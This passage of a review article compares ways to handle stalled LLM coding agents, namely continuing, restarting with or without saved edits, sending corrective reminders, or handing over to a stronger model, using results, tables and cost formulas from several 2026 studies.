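where R(B − b) is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining tokens, and V(h) is the value of the current run if it continues.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has 75,000 tokens to fix a bug, and an alarm goes off at 20,000. Out of ten attempts by the same agent, five would succeed, after 35,000, 45,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 tokens. The other five would run out of tokens and fail. A new attempt started at the alarm would have only 55,000 tokens, which is not enough for the two slowest successes.

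| | Continue every run | Restart every run at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens available to the final attempt | 75,000 | 55,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 30% |
| Average tokens used | 63,500 | 71,500 |

Restarting runs at random solves fewer tasks and uses more tokens, because each new attempt has to repeat the first 20,000 tokens of work. Restarting is worthwhile only for runs whose chance of success has fallen below 30%. A monitor that can't tell which attempts at the same task are more likely to succeed will flag runs that still have an average chance of 50%. This is one reason Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a monitor needs a high within-task AUROC before stopping runs is worthwhile.

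If the harness gives the replacement a fresh budget, a new attempt at this bug again has a 50% chance of success. Restarting any run whose chance is below 50% then solves more tasks, but the first 20,000 tokens are used in addition to the fresh budget. Restarting is worthwhile only if the extra successes justify the extra tokens.

Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, derive a rule for this case. Let S be the amount already spent, E the expected cost of a complete attempt, p_R the chance of success after a restart and p_K the chance if the agent continues. If continuing costs only the unfinished part, E − S, the cost per success is (S + E)/p_R for a restart and E/p_K for continuing. Restarting is cheaper when

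S/E < p_R/p_K − 1

If an agent has spent 20,000 tokens and a complete attempt takes 60,000, a run with a 30% chance of success is worth restarting only if a new attempt has a chance above 40%. In tests with one model, when interruptions came early, restarting used 22% less energy per success than continuing. When they came late, continuing used 24% less than restarting. However, these interruptions were temporary failures of a model or tool call, not stalls.

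### Restarting with the edits saved

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for restarting. In the system it describes, FailFast decides when to stop a run, and RestartSmart restarts the same model with access to the old edits.

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. The researchers trained it on the final results of runs and on intermediate test results. To get the intermediate results, they replayed each run's commands and measured the share of fail-to-pass tests that passed at each point. They also trained it to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task. During a live run, FailFast raises an alarm only after several high risk scores, and it can't do so before step 20 of a possible 100.

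The researchers trained this monitor on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on four models, using 100 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five runs each. They set the threshold to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopping flagged runs without replacing them saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens. The highest figure was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on step count saved 11.4%. But FailFast also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, about 3% of all that model's runs, which would have lowered its solve rate from 66.6% to about 63.4%.

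RestartSmart starts a new attempt after an alarm to try to increase the number of successes. The harness first lets the old run continue until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another, so that the saved patch isn't half finished. The new attempt starts with an empty history and an unmodified copy of the code. It gets a tool that can show, apply or remove the old edits, and a warning that they may be wrong. The researchers didn't give it a written summary because they had noticed that summaries tied the new attempt to the old reasoning.

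Each model in these tests had a monitor trained on its own runs. The next table uses a looser threshold, set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

| Agent's model | No restart | Restart from nothing | Restart with edits | Extra tokens, from nothing | Extra tokens, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
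| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The percentages for Qwen3.6-27B translate into counts of runs. FailFast stopped 194 of 500, of which 80 would have succeeded.

| What would have happened | Number of runs | Solved after restart from nothing | Solved after restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Success | 80 | 58 | 73 |
| Total | 194 | 81 | 106 |

Restarting with the old run's edits rescued ten more failing runs than restarting from nothing and preserved 15 more successes. So more than half of the advantage came from reducing the harm false alarms did to runs that would have succeeded. Those runs often contain a correct or nearly correct fix, which the new attempt can check and submit. When the harness stopped the old run at the alarm without waiting for the edits to settle, the restart lost 18.8% of the would-be successes instead of 8.8%.

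Solving an additional 5.2% of the tasks took 43.8% more tokens, so each additional success used about as many tokens as eight ordinary runs. The restart with edits also used more tokens than the restart from nothing, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal token use. All the gains over unassisted runs were statistically significant, but the tests treated the five runs of each task as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Qwen3.6-27B was the only individual model for which the restart with edits did significantly better than the restart from nothing.

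### Early alarms and restarts from nothing

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded coding runs. The runs cover four combinations of model and harness, with many attempts at the same issue.

The researchers made their main comparison at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still active. By then, 87.5% of runs in the largest collection had run a test and 32.8% had edited code. Yet predictors based on action counts performed at about chance level, with a within-task AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. A language-model monitor adapted from FailFast also scored 0.50 on 32,406 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51, which rules out all but a very weak signal.

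To test restarts, Srinivasan and colleagues stopped recorded runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded run of the same task. The two attempts shared one token cap. The learned rule stopped the runs that scored lowest on the predictor based on the issue and action counts. A control stopped the same number at random. The table shows the share of tasks solved with a cap of 75,000 tokens when each rule stopped half of the active runs.

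| Harness and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

In two settings the learned rule beat random stopping, by up to 1.98 points, even though the monitors couldn't rank attempts at the same task. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two tasks have ten runs each, and each rule stops ten runs in total.

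| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the run continues | 80% | 10% |
| Chance after a restart on the remaining budget | 50% | 5% |
| Runs stopped at random | 5 | 5 |
| Runs stopped by the learned rule | 0 | 10 |

Random stopping loses an average of 5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.75 successes. The learned rule loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 because it stops no runs of the easy task. It loses 1.25 fewer successes than random stopping, even though it doesn't distinguish between runs of the same task. Continuing every run would have lost no successes.

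In general, let v_i be the change in the chance of success from restarting run i, and let D_i be the learned rule's probability of stopping that run minus the random rule's. The learned rule's advantage over random stopping is the sum of two parts:

choosing tasks = (1/N) Σ_t n_t D̄_t v̄_t

choosing attempts = (1/N) Σ_t Σ_i (D_i − D̄_t)(v_i − v̄_t)

Here N is the number of starting runs, n_t is the number of runs of task t still active at the alarm, and the bars mark averages over those runs. The second part is positive only if the rule tends to stop the attempts on a task that gain the most, or lose the least, from a restart.

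In the SWE-agent setting, choosing tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. For OpenHands with Qwen3.5, choosing tasks added 0.88 points and choosing attempts subtracted 0.11. A harness could choose tasks this way before the run starts, without using 20,000 tokens first.

The researchers tested 224 configurations, covering every combination of four caps, seven thresholds, both stopping rules and all four settings. In 216 of them, continuing solved at least as many tasks with no more tokens, and was better on at least one of these measures. Another seven were ties. The remaining configuration solved 0.003 percentage points more tasks than continuing did, but used an average of 376 more tokens per run.

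In half of these comparisons, a replacement run had little chance of doing better. The caps of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens left it only 10,000 or 30,000, and 91% to 100% of runs need more than that. The caps of 75,000 and 100,000 are a fairer test, and continuing still did better in 111 of those 112 comparisons.

In mathematical reasoning, Bulut likewise found that continuing a model's own work beat restarting in all nine comparisons with equal token budgets. But the reasoning in those comparisons had already reached a high chance of success, so the result is weak evidence about stalled work.

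### How far the two studies agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different step budgets. In FailFast-RestartSmart, a new attempt gets a full allowance of steps, while in *Continue or Restart?* it gets only the steps left under the cap. A new attempt with a full allowance has the agent's ordinary chance of solving the task, so it can match the old run on average even when the monitor can't tell good attempts from bad ones.

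The results for Qwen3.6-27B fit this explanation. Of the 194 runs that FailFast stopped, 80 would have succeeded if they had continued, and 81 succeeded when restarted from scratch. The stopped runs had a below-average chance of success, but fresh attempts at the same tasks did no better, as one would expect if the monitor mostly detects hard tasks.

Results from the weaker Qwen3.5-9B give some evidence that FailFast's stopping decisions reflect real information about the run. With the threshold set to stop about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, FailFast stopped 167 of the model's runs, 24 of which would have succeeded. When those 167 runs were restarted from scratch, 37 succeeded.

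Most of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from whether a restarted agent keeps its earlier work. *Continue or Restart?* tested only restarts from nothing, and in FailFast-RestartSmart, restarting Qwen3.6-27B without its old edits also gained almost nothing. In both studies, then, discarding a strong agent's work brought little or no benefit.

Timing probably matters too. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence but leaves less budget for a replacement. FailFast can wait until well after step 20 for enough evidence. In the largest collection that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, within-task AUROC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of runs were still active by then.

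Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that late alarms and the intermediate test results used in training may explain why FailFast performs better. The monitor in *Continue or Restart?* learned only from final results. But in FailFast's own comparison, adding the intermediate test results had mixed effects. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at the strictest threshold but lowered it from 72.2% to 70.3% at the loosest.

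Nobody has reported a within-task AUROC for FailFast, so its ability to recognise a bad run remains unclear. Restarts with saved edits also haven't been tested under a shared token cap, where their higher token use could cancel the benefit, or compared with giving the original run the same extra tokens.

The saved edits could also preserve the cause of a stall. In the stale-cache run, a restart after step 10 would leave the agent with six edits to the wrong file. It might discard them and look elsewhere, or it might try to repair them.

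### Reminders and corrective feedback

Sending the agent a message takes fewer resources than restarting it and keeps all its work, but it can still turn a successful run into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic whose AUROC for predicting failure was 0.94. When the critic's estimate of the risk of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either added a warning or undid the last action and let the agent try again. It could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

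The table compares success without the critic to success with the best of four versions of the intervention. ALFWorld is a set of tasks in a simulated household.

| Task set | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

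No version improved success on the first two task sets, and MiniMax lost about 26 points or more on both. The small gains on ALFWorld are slightly overstated, because the table shows the best version, chosen after the results were known.

Whether an intervention helps overall depends on three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

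p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs failed anyway. About 89% did, and success rose by about 4.7 points in the pilot. The later test on 202 tasks found a gain of 2.8 points for the best version with a warning. So few runs in the pilot succeeded without help that its estimate of d is very rough.

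Vasudev and colleagues recommend this kind of pilot before turning on an intervention. It requires running the same tasks with and without the intervention. Because r and d depend on the agent and the kind of task, estimates from question answering may not apply to coding.

The critic may be part of the problem. Its AUROC pools steps from 21 test tasks, so much of its accuracy may come from recognising hard questions. But better prediction would have had limited benefit here. On HotpotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, although that requires a perfect way to choose.

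Timing was a larger problem. All the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs that would have succeeded almost at once. Undoing a single action could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interventions. For Qwen-3-8B, a simple rule that intervened only after step 5 reached 53.0%, close to the critic's best result of 54.7%. Both were below the 57.0% reached without intervention.

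More detailed advice can also help one agent and hurt another. SWE-PRM, a 2025 system, has a strong model look for problems such as repeated exploration and loops, then advise the coding agent. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser. Their version raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. Gemma4-31B gained 0.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.050 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.060 for Qwen3.6-27B), so the pattern needs a larger test.

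The largest live trial comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks coding agents at regular intervals for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. When it detects a problem, it adds specific advice to the agent's history. In runs with one intervention, the agent recovered 90.9% of the time, as classified by a judge model, and 94.3% of the time when the problem was a loop. In runs with several interventions, recovery from loops fell to 73.8%.

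These rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw some recover before the advice arrived. The judge checked only the next 15 steps to see whether the same problem had stopped and the agent was moving forward. It could therefore count an agent as recovered when the agent had replaced a repeated call with varied repetition.

A 15-day randomised trial gives firmer evidence. Turning the system on reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%. This suggests a real but modest benefit, though the trial didn't measure whether the resulting code was correct. Agents most often failed to recover because they ignored the advice, which happened in 37% of the failures the team examined. Studies of simpler loop reminders found little or no gain in tasks solved.

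### Handing over to a stronger model

A stronger model may find an approach that the first one missed. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer. In one of its cases, a weak agent spent 23 steps browsing and searching without installing an extension for an office program. A stronger model took over at step 24, switched to the command line and installed it.

That is a single chosen example. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the average effect of switching from a weaker to a stronger model on SWE-bench Verified. They switched at fixed points in the run, without waiting for an alarm, and varied what the stronger model received. The table shows averages over seven switch points.

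| What the stronger model receives | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7: solved | Cost per task | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover, weaker model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Full history and edits | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Weaker model's summary and edits | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edits only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing, a restart from the original code | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

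In both pairs, passing on the full history led to fewer solved tasks than passing on anything else. The weaker model's mistakes in that history seem to have held the stronger model back. For the Claude pair, passing on the full history also cost more than restarting from scratch with Opus, because Opus had to process the long history at every step. The restart figures combine existing runs, so their success rate is the stronger model's ordinary one by design.

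Saved edits helped in FailFast-RestartSmart, but a restart without them did better in Ganz and colleagues' test. RestartSmart offers a model its own earlier edits as an option, while Ganz and colleagues left a weaker model's edits in place. Many of their switches away from the weaker model also came early, when its edits may have been unfinished.

History can be more useful in research, where an agent collects evidence as it goes. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a stronger GPT model given the full history recovered 95.8% of the accuracy gap between it and the weaker model. This still cost more than starting fresh with the stronger model.

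Timing a handover involves the same tradeoff as timing a restart. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) points out that switching too early gives up the savings from the cheaper model, while switching too late may leave too little room to recover. Training a monitor to choose the moment is difficult because, when a handover wouldn't help, the run may be going well or the task may be too hard for the stronger model too.

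Some of the benefit of a handover comes from having a second attempt. Shi and Assunção calculated that passing every failed issue to one fixed second model would solve 6.9 percentage points more issues than the best single model. Choosing the most promising model for each issue in advance added only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The 6.9-point gain depends on the harness knowing exactly which runs have failed, so one relying on a real monitor would gain less.
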